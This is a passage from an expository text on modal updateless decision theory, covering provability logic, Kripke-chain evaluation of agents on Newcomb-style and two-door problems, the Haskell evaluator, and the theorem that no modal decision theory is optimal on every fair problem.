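| ⊥ | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | no | no |
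| A | A ↔ □(A → A) | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

In the third row, O occurs exactly when the agent acts. PA proves the tautology A → A, so the agent acts and gets O. In the last row, O occurs exactly when the agent does not act. A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the equation and its solution, □⊥, are the same as in the second row. The agent does not act, so O occurs, although PA cannot prove that O occurs.

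The agent gets O in every case where O is possible. cousin_it called the connection "logical causality" because A influences O without any physical process linking them. In the comments, Demski objected that the name suggested an ability to reason from any mathematical falsehood, such as "what if π = 3?", whereas the method covers only suppositions about the agent's own actions.

In the last row, the agent succeeds because its default, when it finds no proof, is not to act. It never checks whether *not* acting leads to O. An agent with several actions and outcomes has to check them all.

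### Modal UDT

Modal UDT goes through the outcome levels from best to worst, and at each level goes through the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action that provably leads to the level in question. In the style of the earlier universe program, with "provable" standing for provability in PA:

```
def agent():
    for level in levels:        # best first
        for action in actions:  # in a fixed order
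            if provable("if agent() == action, then universe() == level"):
                return action
    return default
```

Starting with the best level keeps a misleading proof about a poor outcome from ending the search too early. The quoted sentence refers to both programs without running them, and the agent obtains its own source code by quining. A halting oracle can answer each query by determining whether a program that searches for a PA proof of the sentence halts.

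To turn the algorithm into formulas, write ai → uj for "action i leads to level j", and arrange the pairs (j, i) in the order of the search. The search stops at (j, i) if PA proves that implication and none of the earlier ones:

H(j, i) = □(ai → uj) ∧ ¬□(ai′ → uj′) for every earlier pair (j′, i′).

Let M be the formula for an unsuccessful search, the conjunction of ¬□(ai → uj) over all pairs. The condition for taking action i is then

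Fi = H(1, i) ∨ H(2, i) ∨ … ∨ H(n, i),

with "∨ M" added for the default action. With two actions, two levels and action 2 as the default, the formulas come to

F1 = □(a1 → u1) ∨ (¬□(a2 → u1) ∧ □(a1 → u2)),

F2 = ¬F1.

Exactly one of the Fi is true. If PA proves none of the m × n implications, M is true and every H(j, i) is false. If PA proves at least one, M is false and H(j, i) is true only for the first provable pair in the search order. In both cases exactly one of these formulas is true, and each formula belongs to exactly one action. The argument uses only propositional logic, treating each boxed implication as a single unit, so it can be carried out in GL.

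The Fi still contain the agent's own actions, but a modal decision theory takes only outcomes as variables. Applying the fixed-point theorem again removes the actions. Every ai in the Fi is inside a box, so the equations ai ↔ Fi(a, u) have solutions Ti(u) that contain only the outcome variables. *A primer on provability logic* notes that variables inside boxes in the original equations stay inside boxes in the solution, so the list T1, …, Tm is a modal decision theory. In practice one can skip this step and solve Ai ↔ Fi(A, P(A)) directly, since the uniqueness of the fixed point guarantees the same answer.

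When the search succeeds, the agent gets the level it found. It takes action i because PA proves that action i leads to level j, and since PA proves only true things, level j occurs. This is enough to solve Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, whose levels are (⊥, a1, a2, ⊥). If PA proved that either action led to the $1,001,000 of level 1, the agent would take that action and receive a logically impossible payoff. So no such proof exists, and the search moves on to level 2. The first implication there is "if the agent one-boxes, it one-boxes", which PA proves immediately. Modal UDT therefore one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

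### From halting oracles to modal formulas

The direct predecessor of this agent appeared in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and Slepnev. The agent in an earlier formalization searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the description of the universe determined that length. Without a limit, a program that stops at the first proof it finds could act on a misleading one before reaching the proof that matters. The oracle removes both problems because it reveals whether a proof exists, regardless of its length or when a search would find it. The box of provability logic likewise means that a proof exists, with no limit on its length and no reference to search order.

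The 2011 agent searched for a proof of each action's payoff, then took the action with the highest proven payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014) described the same model, including the requirement of a proof for every action. If any action lacked a proof, the 2011 algorithm's instruction was to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Before this search, the agent applied the "chicken rule", which made it take any action that it provably would not take.

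cousin_it's modal version of November 2014 drops the chicken rule and replaces the breakdown with a default. Its algorithm first collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then picks the action with the best outcome, with ties going to the action that comes first. This gives the same choice as the best-to-worst search, since the best implication in the collection is the first one that the search would meet. For one action variable a1 and one outcome variable o1, where the agent wants o1 to be true, cousin_it's formula is

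F1 = □(a1 → o1) ∨ (□(a1 → ¬o1) ∧ ¬□(¬a1 → o1)).

This is the two-action formula above, with ¬a1 in place of a2 and o1 and ¬o1 as the two levels.

If O is impossible, the small agent does not act, but the agent given by the full formula does. It can prove that both of its options lead to the bad outcome, so it chooses the one it lists first, which is acting.

Fallenstein saw two advantages in the new formulation. It put UDT in the same framework as programs like FairBot, so one could compare them, and it might lead to an "interpreter" that would use modal logic to work out the behaviour of a program with a halting oracle.

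### Order, default and axioms

The algorithm's designer must choose the order of the actions, the default and the proof system. The order can determine whether the agent wins, even though it looks like only a tie-breaker. In the earlier fair problem with two doors, for example, a prize lies behind door 1 if PA is consistent and behind door 2 if it is not, so door 1 wins because PA is consistent.

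If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the first implication in the search, and the agent would take the first action on its list. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes the other action, PA is consistent.

Suppose the agent lists door 2 first. PA then proves "if the agent opens door 1, PA is consistent", meaning that opening door 1 leads to the prize. The search checks only one implication before this, that opening door 2 leads to the prize. PA can't prove that one, because the agent would then open door 2 and get no prize, making the implication false. So the agent opens door 1 and gets the prize.

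Suppose instead that it lists door 1 first. PA now proves "if the agent opens door 2, PA is consistent", which means that opening door 2 leads to nothing. To prove that door 1 leads to the prize, PA would have to prove that it is consistent if the agent opens door 1. Together with the corresponding fact about door 2, this would prove PA's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. PA also can't prove that door 2 leads to the prize or that door 1 leads to nothing, because in each case the agent would act on the proof and make its conclusion false. The search therefore ends at its last implication, that door 2 leads to nothing, and the agent opens door 2 because it has proved this.

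The agent doesn't use its default in either run. The default matters in a slightly harder version, where the prize is behind door 1 if PA does not prove its own inconsistency (¬□□⊥) and behind door 2 otherwise. Door 1 still wins. If the agent lists door 1 first, evaluating the formulas on the chain of possible worlds shows that PA proves none of the four implications, so the agent takes its default and wins only if that is door 1.

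Stronger axioms make the search order and the default action irrelevant in both versions of the two-door problem. To let the agent search for proofs in PA plus an extra axiom φ, we replace each □(ai → uj) with □(φ → (ai → uj)). The actions and outcomes are still inside boxes, so the fixed point still exists. In the original version, PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that door 1 leads to the prize. It can't prove the same about door 2, because its axioms are true, so the agent opens door 1. PA+2 does the same for the harder version. The extra axioms must be true, because an agent that reasons from a false one may not get the outcome it proved.

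### In what sense the agent is updateless

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the forum LessWrong. According to the online article *updateless decision theory*, it began as something like a guess at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory, whose details Yudkowsky had been slow to publish. An updateless agent chooses the plan judged best from the start, with a response to each possible observation, and carries out the part that applies, rather than revising its picture of the world after an observation and then choosing the best remaining move.

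*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the difference with a blackmail problem. A researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial trading agent has written a computer virus that would crash the market. If the researcher deploys it, the agent has a day to pay $100 million, or else both sides lose at least $150 million. The researcher deploys the virus only if the agent will pay. Causal decision theory recommends paying once the virus is out, because paying is then cheaper than refusing. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus, but would not have deployed it against an agent that would refuse to pay.

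Let a1 be the plan "pay if threatened" and a2 the plan "refuse if threatened", and suppose the researcher predicts by running the agent. The levels, from best to worst, are no loss, a loss of $100 million and a loss of $150 million or more, so the problem is (a2, a1, ⊥). PA proves that a2 leads to the best level, because the statement to prove is a2 → a2. If the agent lists refusal first, it stops there, and its formula for refusing is ⊤. If it lists payment first, it first checks whether a1 → a2 is provable. Since a1 → a2 is equivalent to ¬a1, the equation for paying is a1 ↔ □¬a1, and its solution is □⊥. The agent refuses in both cases, but PA can prove that it will only if refusal is listed first.

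This result depends on the encoding as well as on modal UDT's formulas. If we instead encoded the situation after the threat has arrived, with the virus as a fixed fact, the problem would be (a1, a2), with a loss of $100 million ranked above a loss of $150 million, and the same agent would pay. Modal UDT is updateless because it has no step for taking in observations and chooses among whole plans, but the encoder must supply a problem that begins before the observation.

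The agent's choice depends on every relevant theorem of PA, including theorems about the agent itself. To be updateless about logic as well, it would have to choose a policy without first taking those theorems as given, and a search for proofs in a fixed system cannot do that.

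## Computing what happens, one world at a time

The equations that link an agent to its problem have exactly one solution, and the fixed-point theorem gives a method for finding it. The method is laborious by hand because each solved equation has to be substituted into the next, which makes the formulas grow. It is quicker to compute the truth value of every formula at an imaginary "world 0", then at world 1, and so on until the values stop changing. The final values give the agent's real action and outcome.

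### Worlds and what they see

The worlds come from Kripke models, the standard way of interpreting modal formulas. A Kripke model is a set of worlds with a relation that fixes which worlds each world "sees". Every variable is true or false at each world, and the connectives work as usual within a world. The formula □A is true at a world if A is true at every world it sees. If a world sees no worlds, every formula of the form □A is true there, even □⊥, because it sees no world where A could be false.

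In a finite model for GL, no world sees itself, and the relation is transitive, so if one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first also sees the third. These conditions make Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, true at every world. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at a world w but □A is false. Then w sees some world where A is false. Since the model is finite and has no loops, one of these worlds, v, sees no world where A is false. So □A is true at v while A is false, which makes □A → A false at v. But w sees v, so □(□A → A) is false at w, which contradicts the assumption. Krister Segerberg proved completeness, the converse result that GL proves every formula that is true at every world of every finite model of this kind.

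For closed formulas we need only one model, an endless chain in which world 0 sees nothing and each later world n sees worlds 0 to n−1. One model is enough because a closed formula has the same truth value at any two worlds of the same rank. The rank of a world is the length of the longest path that starts there and moves at each step to a world visible from the current one. A world of rank r sees worlds of every rank from 0 to r−1, since the longest path passes through all these ranks and transitivity makes every later world on the path visible from the start. It sees no world of rank r or more, because then it would have a path longer than r.

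It follows, by induction on the formula, that a closed formula has the same value at any world of rank r as at world r of the chain. This is clear for ⊤ and ⊥, and the connectives preserve it. For □A, a world of rank r sees worlds of exactly the ranks 0 to r−1, as does world r of the chain, and A has matching values there. So if a closed formula is true at every world of the chain, it is true in every finite model, and GL proves it. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the equivalent statement that GL and the logic of finite chains prove the same closed formulas.

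Variables spoil the argument, because two worlds of the same rank can give p different values. Take the formula

□(□⊥ → p) ∨ □(□⊥ → ¬p).

On the chain, □⊥ is true only at world 0. Since p is either true or false there, one half of the formula holds at every world. But if a world sees two dead ends, one with p true and one with p false, both halves are false there, so GL doesn't prove the formula. That is the right result, because the formula means that PA, with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves or refutes p. By Rosser's stronger version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, this theory neither proves nor refutes some sentences. Decision problems avoid this difficulty because no variables remain once the agent is inserted.

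### Three ways to read the chain

The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1, and in general □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the first n worlds. So the consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false at the worlds below n and true at world n and above. This gives three rules for a closed formula φ.

- **PA proves φ if and only if φ is true at every world.** PA and GL prove the same closed formulas, and GL proves those that are true all along the chain.
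- **PA+n proves φ if and only if φ is true from world n up.** PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. Below world n this conditional is true whatever φ is, because its "if" part is false. From world n up it has the same value as φ.
- **φ is true if and only if it is true at all high enough worlds.** Every closed formula keeps the same value from some world on, as the next subsection proves. If that value is "true" from world n up, then PA+n proves φ, and PA+n proves nothing false. If it is "false", the same reasoning applies to ¬φ.

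The last rule also shows that for every closed formula, some PA+n proves or refutes it. For formulas with variables, Saitou and Noguchi use a similar test. They attach an endless chain to a finite model and check whether the formula is "eventually always" true along the chain.

For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ is true, which happens only at world 0. The three rules then give the earlier results that FairBot really defects and that this is provable in PA+1 but not in PA.

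No world on the chain is the real one, because at world n, PA+n is inconsistent and the weaker systems are consistent, whereas in reality all of them are consistent. The low worlds are possibilities that PA can't exclude, since excluding them would mean proving its own consistency. They matter to an agent that reasons in PA because it can prove only statements that are also true in them.

### The algorithm, and why it stops

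The first step in evaluating an agent on a problem is to list every distinct boxed formula in the equations for the actions and outcomes.

1. At world 0, set every box to true.
2. Use the boxes to work out the agent's action, then use the boxes and the action to work out the outcome.
3. Go up one world. There □A is true if both □A and A were true at the world below, and false otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no box changes from one world to the next.

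Step 3 needs only the world just below, because world n+1 sees world n and everything that world n sees. Step 2 is not circular, because a modal decision theory refers to outcomes only inside boxes, and the boxes depend only on worlds already computed.

Once a box is false it stays false, because if A fails at some world, □A is false at every higher world. So k distinct boxes can change value at most k times in total. If no box changes between world n and world n+1, then every other formula also has the same value at both worlds, so step 3 gives the same boxes again at world n+2, and nothing changes after that. At least one box must therefore change at each step until the values settle, so all values are final by world k. All k steps can be necessary. For example, □ᵏ⊥ contains k boxes, and it is true up to world k−1 and false at world k.

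The run also produces the closed formulas that the fixed-point theorem guarantees. World n is the only world where □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true, so we can describe any finite list of worlds by joining such formulas with "or". If a formula is true at all but finitely many worlds, we describe the exceptions and negate that description. Logicians call the result a normal form. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (Bou and Joosten, 2011) cites the theorem that every closed formula of GL is provably equivalent to a formula in normal form.

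The number of boxes can't exceed the length of the formulas, so the time grows at most roughly with the square of their length. The earlier example has two moves and ten possible observations, which give 1,024 plans. With four outcome levels, modal UDT has 4,096 implications to check. If the problem contains no boxes of its own, the values settle by world 4,096, after about 17 million box updates, which a computer can do quickly.

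Formulas with variables are much harder. Deciding whether GL proves them is PSPACE-complete, and Švejdar showed in *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom* (2004) that this holds even with a single variable. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Bou and Joosten note that in K4, a modal logic that keeps transitivity but lacks Löb's axiom, deciding closed formulas, which have no variables, is also PSPACE-complete. Closed formulas are easier in GL because Löb's axiom reduces all its models to one chain.

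Adding more kinds of provability can also make the problem hard again. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, studied a logic with infinitely many kinds of box, each for a stronger notion of provability than the one before. An algorithm can decide the closed formulas in polynomial time if the number of kinds is fixed, but the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number is unlimited. The systems PA+n don't add this difficulty, because GL can express provability in all of them with one kind of box.

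### Newcomb's problem, run by hand

Against a simulating predictor, the levels of Newcomb's problem are (⊥, a1, a2, ⊥), where a1 is one-boxing and a2 is two-boxing. Suppose modal UDT tries one-boxing first at each level. It looks for proofs of three implications, in this order:

1. One-boxing leads to $1,001,000. This is a1 → ⊥, or simply ¬a1.
2. Two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. This is a2 → ⊥, or ¬a2.
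3. One-boxing leads to $1,000,000. This is a1 → a1, which PA proves.

The search never goes past the third, so only two boxes can change.

| World | □¬a1 | □¬a2 | Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | false | true | two-boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 and up | false | false | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |

At world 0, □¬a1 and □¬a2 are both true and the agent acts on the first, so it one-boxes. That makes ¬a1 false at world 0, so □¬a1 is false from world 1 up. But ¬a2 is true at world 0, so □¬a2 is still true at world 1, and the agent two-boxes there. That makes ¬a2 false at world 1, so □¬a2 is false from world 2 up. From there on, the agent finds only the third proof and one-boxes. Since these are the final values, modal UDT actually one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

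The agent's behavior at the two low worlds looks strange because PA is unreliable there. At world 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that one-boxing brings $1,001,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, but gets only $1,000,000. At world 1, PA is consistent but falsely proves that it is inconsistent. It therefore also proves that the agent acts as it does at world 0, one-boxing rather than two-boxing. "If the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000" then follows by explosion, so the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. In reality, PA proves neither claim about getting $1,001,000.

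Still, the agent's action is not a theorem of PA. Since a2 is equivalent to ¬a1, the search comes down to one equation,

a1 ↔ □¬a1 ∨ ¬□a1,

and the table gives its solution, □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. This formula is false at world 1, so neither PA nor PA+1 proves that the agent one-boxes. PA+2 does.

If the agent tries two-boxing first, it two-boxes at world 0 and one-boxes from world 1 up. Its formula for one-boxing is then ¬□⊥, which PA+1 already proves. The payoff is the same, but the agent is easier to predict.

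### Two doors and four failed proofs

In the harder version of the two-door problem, the prize is behind door 1 if PA does not prove its own inconsistency (¬□□⊥) and behind door 2 otherwise. On the chain, the prize is therefore behind door 2 at worlds 0 and 1 and behind door 1 from world 2 up. The table below shows the run for an agent that lists door 1 first. The middle columns show whether each implication is provable, in the order the agent checks them.

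| World | Prize | Door 1 wins | Door 2 wins | Door 1 loses | Door 2 loses | Agent opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | door 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | door 1 |
| 1 | door 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | door 2 |
| 2 | door 1 | no | yes | yes | no | door 2 |
| 3 | door 1 | no | no | yes | no | door 1 |
| 4 and up | door 1 | no | no | no | no | default |

An implication fails only at a world where the agent opens the named door and doesn't get the stated result. At world 0 the agent opens door 1 and gets nothing, which rules out a proof of "door 1 wins" at every higher world. At world 1 it opens door 2 and wins, which rules out "door 2 loses". At world 2 it opens door 2 again, but the prize has moved, so "door 2 wins" is ruled out too. At world 3 the agent has "proved" that opening door 1 leads to nothing, so it opens door 1 and wins, which rules out the last remaining proof, "door 1 loses".

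From world 4 up, the search finds nothing, so the agent falls back on its default. The table shows this in only five short rows, while ordinary deduction would take four separate arguments that PA does not prove some statement.

### The Haskell program

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote an evaluator for GL in Haskell. Given two modal agents, it computes whether they cooperate or defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which they co-wrote, used it as a second check on its results. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later added modal UDT, so that the program could also compute what this agent does in a given decision problem.

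The new agent takes only a few lines. Its inputs are a number for the strength of the proof system, a universe and a default action. Two nested loops carry out the search through outcomes and actions, and the innermost line does the work:

```
mIf (boxk level (Var b %> univ a)) (mReturn b)
```

In this code, `a` is an outcome and `b` is an action. `Var b %> univ a` is the implication "if the agent takes action b, the universe returns outcome a". `boxk level` turns this implication into the formula for its provability in PA+n, where n is the value of `level`. If that formula is true, the agent returns b.

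The code is therefore nearly a copy of the informal definition, and one can try a variant of the agent by changing a line. The agent's program contains the variable for its own action, as in the equations for modal UDT, and the evaluator can handle this without anyone first solving for a fixed point.

Fallenstein and Soares tried the program on a proving predictor, for which they thought they already had a proof on the whiteboard. The program gave a different answer, that modal UDT takes whatever its default action is. They rechecked their proof, found a mistake, and then proved by hand that the program was right.

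The program's agreement with the corrected proof is decent evidence that the program works, but the published test covered only this one problem. Fallenstein and Soares wrote the code quickly, did not guarantee that it was correct, and asked others to check it. The agreement supports the answer for the proving predictor more than it supports the code in general. For example, the test could easily miss a bug that appears only with three or more actions.

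Even a flawless evaluator can't check whether the formulas match the problem the user intended. If the user types a1 where the predictor should be looking for a proof of a1, the program will give the right answer to a different problem. Running examples also can't establish a general theorem, since each run covers one agent and one problem.

The chain can also help with general theorems, but a person has to supply the argument. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma called WaitFairBot, with one member for each number K. WaitFairBot defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does. At any later world n, it cooperates only if the opponent cooperated with it at every world from K to n−1. Barasz and colleagues state that no modal agent that defects against DefectBot achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, and they sketch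 a proof in a footnote.

Suppose the agent defects against DefectBot from world n up, and let K be greater than n. A modal agent's move at a world depends only on what happens at lower worlds, and WaitFairBot behaves like DefectBot at all worlds below K. So the agent defects at world K. WaitFairBot can cooperate at higher worlds only if the agent cooperates at K, so it defects at every higher world too. This argument covers every K above n, whereas runs could check only finitely many values of K.

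### Tableaux: starting from the conclusion

Posts on LessWrong in 2026 described another way to work with Kripke models by hand, the tableau method, and applied it to agents that act on proofs. To show that GL proves a formula, one assumes that the formula is false at some world and writes down everything that follows. A disjunction splits the page into a branch for each case. A false □A requires a new visible world where A is false. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no model makes the formula false, so GL proves it. If a branch can't be extended and contains no contradiction, it describes a model where the formula fails.

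A tableau for GL needs one special rule. When □A is false, we may choose as the new world a visible world where A is false but which sees no further failure of A, so □A is true there. We used this step to prove Löb's axiom above.

For example, when FairBot plays against its own copy, its cooperation p satisfies p ↔ □p at every world. Suppose p is false at some world. Then □p is also false there, so that world sees another where p is false and □p is true. But the equation makes p true at this second world, a contradiction. FairBot therefore provably cooperates with itself.

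*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one of these posts, interprets the worlds as layers of simulation: the real situation, my picture of my opponent, my opponent's picture of me in that picture, and so on. It compares FairBot with a variant based on a suggestion by Andrew Critch. If x stands for the variant's cooperation and y for its opponent's, the variant satisfies x ↔ □(□x → y). It therefore cooperates exactly when it is provable that, if its cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. The post's proof that the variant cooperates with its copy goes two worlds deep, which its author found natural, while the proof for the original FairBot goes four deep.

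The difference turned out to be in the proofs. A later post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, notes that the variant's condition is equivalent to the original one, x ↔ □y. This can be checked on the chain. If the opponent cooperates at every world, both conditions are always true. Otherwise, let m be the first world where the opponent defects. Both conditions are true at every world up to and including m. At world m, □x is true and y is false, so □x → y is false, and both conditions are false from world m+1 up. With the special rule for GL, the tableau for the original FairBot also needed only two worlds.

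The picture of nested simulations must also account for inconsistency. The post's author first noticed this when trying to prove that the variant defects against DefectBot. The proof needs the assumption that PA is consistent, because every search for a proof succeeds at a world that sees nothing. The problem gets worse when one agent checks how another would behave, since the assumption must then hold one world further down. PrudentBot, an agent from the paper by Barasz and colleagues, handles this by using PA+1 for one of its two tests. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot passes the second test because it defects against DefectBot at every world from 1 up. It would fail the same test in PA because it cooperates with DefectBot at world 0.

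For a fully specified agent and problem, the chain is the better tool. It never branches, and one run gives every action and outcome, along with the strength of the system needed to prove them. Tableaux are useful when something is left unspecified, because they allow variables, so a single tableau can cover every possible opponent.

### Certified answers

Proof assistants, which accept a theorem only after checking each logical step, can remove most of the need to trust the evaluator's code. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2022) formalizes GL in one such assistant, proves that GL is sound and complete for finite models, and builds an automatic prover on top. The prover searches much as a tableau does, tracking which formula belongs to which world. If the search succeeds, HOL Light produces a theorem stating that GL proves the input formula.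 If it fails, the prover prints the information needed to build a model where the formula is false.

This is already enough to certify individual results. To check the run on Newcomb's problem, let A be □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥ and ask the prover for

A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A.

If the prover returned a theorem, that would confirm that A solves the agent's equation. Since the solution is unique, no other action is possible. A mistake in the search procedure could make the prover fail or run forever, but it couldn't produce a false theorem, because HOL Light builds every theorem from its basic rules.

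Saitou and Noguchi went further in the proof assistant Lean. Besides the theorem about chains, they proved the fixed-point theorem with uniqueness and Solovay's theorem that GL captures exactly what PA can prove about provability. The earlier work in HOL Light stayed within modal logic and didn't formalize any results about PA. The HOL Light prover is more practical, however. Saitou and Noguchi proved inside Lean that their version of the search always terminates, but the way they had to define it prevents it from being used to prove formulas automatically. The HOL Light version runs, though its termination is proved only on paper.

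A certified evaluator for modal UDT could avoid both searches, because the chain algorithm handles closed formulas directly. Someone would have to write that algorithm in Lean and prove that it computes the values on the chain. The proof would have to show that k boxes settle within k steps. The existing theorems would then connect the algorithm's output to what PA proves and to what is true.

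## Why every agent fails on some fair problem

In a fair problem, the outcome provably depends only on the action taken. Modal UDT can miss the best outcome on such a problem, even when a program that always takes the same action would get it. Stronger axioms fix each particular failure, but the stronger agent then fails on another fair problem.

### A prize that depends on consistency

The smallest example is the original two-door problem, where action 1 wins the prize if PA is consistent and action 2 wins it otherwise. The table compares modal UDT searching in PA with modal UDT searching in PA+1. Both try action 1 first.

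| World | Winning action | Agent using PA | The proof it acts on | Agent using PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | "action 1 wins" | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | "action 2 wins" | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | "action 1 loses" | 1 |
| 3 and up | 1 | 2 | "action 2 loses" | 1 |

The final row gives the real result. As before, the agent using PA takes action 2 because it has proved that action 2 loses, not because it has fallen back on its default. Its algorithm selects an action with a provably bad result over one whose result is unknown.

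The agent using PA+1 gets the prize. The agent using PA would also get it on this problem if it tried action 2 first, but it would then lose in the same way if we swapped the two doors. The agent using PA+1 fails on the harder two-door problem, where the prize depends on the consistency of PA+1. It takes actions 1, 1, 2, 1 at worlds 0 to 3 and action 2 from then on, which is the losing run from the table, starting one world later. For each n, the agent using PA+n fails in the same way when the prize depends on the consistency of PA+n.

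### Omega simulates someone else

These examples concern modal UDT, but in 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone described how to construct a troublesome problem for any decision theory. The post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, targeted Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory (TDT), which one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Omega, a reliable predictor, offers an agent the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. Whichever agent is actually choosing, Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed. A real TDT agent reasons that its choice must match the simulation's, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000. If the transparent box held nearly a million dollars instead of $1,000, the other agent would get nearly twice as much as the TDT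 agent.

drnickbone contrasted this with an openly unfair problem called "Discrimination", where Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT. In the simulation problem, Omega fills the boxes in the same way for everyone, and the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

We can write the same problem with modal UDT, searching in PA, as the simulated agent. Let B1 and B2 be the closed formulas stating that the simulated agent one-boxes and two-boxes. From $1,001,000 down to $0, the levels are

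(a2 ∧ B1, a1 ∧ B1, a2 ∧ B2, a1 ∧ B2).

When modal UDT itself plays, its action provably equals the simulated one, so the list reduces to (⊥, a1, a2, ⊥). This is Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, and modal UDT one-boxes as before. So B1 is true, and any agent that takes both boxes gets the extra $1,000.

### The evil problem

Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about all modal decision theories. The theorem uses an "evil" problem, which compares the agent's action with what a chosen theory T would do on the same problem. The agent gets the best outcome if it acts differently from T and the second best if it acts the same way.

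Let a stand for the agent's actions and b for T's. With at least two actions and two levels, define

- F1(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b),
- F2(a, b) = a ↔ b,
- Fj(a, b) = ⊥ for every lower level j.

The fixed-point theorem gives closed formulas B that satisfy Bi ↔ Ti(F(B, B)) for each action i. The evil problem for T is then P(a) = F(a, B).

The circularity is mild because B ↔ B is a tautology, so F(B, B) is equivalent to the list (⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥). B is therefore what T does when the second-best outcome is certain.

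Inserting B into P gives F(B, B), so B satisfies the equations for T facing the evil problem P. Those equations have only one solution, so B is also what T does, and T gets the second-best outcome.

The problem is fair because B contains no action variables, so those in P(a) all stand outside boxes.

A rival can win by taking action 1 if B1 is false and action 2 if B1 is true, which makes its list (¬B1, B1, ⊥, …, ⊥). It provably never takes the same action as T, so it provably gets the best outcome. Therefore, no modal decision theory is optimal on every fair problem.

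### One rung higher

When the second-best outcome is certain, modal UDT with PA and two actions runs the same search as in Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor. It looks for proofs of ¬a1 and ¬a2, then finds a trivial proof in favor of action 1. B therefore has the same values as in that problem.

| World | Agent using PA (B) | Its outcome | Agent using PA+1 | Its outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
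| 0 | 1 | second best | 1 | second best |
| 1 | 2 | second best | 1 | best |
| 2 | 1 | second best | 1 | second best |
| 3 and up | 1 | second best | 2 | best |

At first, the agent using PA+1 relies on "action 1 gets the best outcome". This is true at world 1, where B is action 2, but false at world 2. From world 3 up, the agent relies on "action 2 gets the best outcome", which never fails.

The agent using PA+1 has an evil problem of its own. There B is action 1 at worlds 0 and 1, action 2 at world 2, and action 1 from world 3 up, so this agent also ends with the second-best outcome. In general, the agent using PA+n takes action 2 on its own evil problem only at world n+1. Running the different versions on each other's evil problems gives a regular pattern:

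| Agent | Evil problem for PA | Evil problem for PA+1 | Evil problem for PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT using PA | second best | second best | second best |
| Modal UDT using PA+1 | best | second best | second best |
| Modal UDT using PA+2 | best | best | second best |
| Always takes action 2 | best | best | best |

For every n, the version of the agent that uses PA+n gets the best outcome on the evil problems for weaker versions, but fails on its own and on those for stronger versions. All these problems really reward action 2, and they differ only at low worlds, which an agent with weak axioms cannot rule out.

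### Is the test rigged?

Several replies to drnickbone objected that anyone can defeat a decision theory by naming it in the problem. One argued that TDT doesn't face the same problem as its rivals, because every other agent knows that it is not the simulated one. KnaveOfAllTrades raised a similar objection in a comment on *Identity and quining in UDT*, Squark's 2015 post about a version of Omega's problem in which the simulated agent uses UDT. The comment imagined a world where a proton beam destroys any machine running a given algorithm before it can act. Squark answered that the beam responds to the algorithm, whereas a problem that penalizes matching a fixed theory's decision responds only to what the agent decides.

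The formulas support Squark's side, because we can state the evil problem for modal UDT with PA without mentioning any agent. Action 2 gets the best outcome unless PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, in which case action 1 does. This is another two-door problem, and someone who had never heard of modal UDT could have written it. A rule against problems that name a particular agent would not exclude it.

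Commenters also suggested a way for TDT to escape. Suppose Alice and Bob run the same code except for a comment containing their names, and Omega says that it simulated Alice. Bob concludes from the different name that he is not the simulated agent and takes both boxes. Modal decision theories can't do this, because two provably equivalent programs satisfy the same equations and so act alike. Modal agents can act differently if their axioms differ, however. If the simulated agent uses PA, modal UDT with PA+1 takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. One participant worried that agents that distinguish themselves from near-copies in this way would also stop cooperating with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

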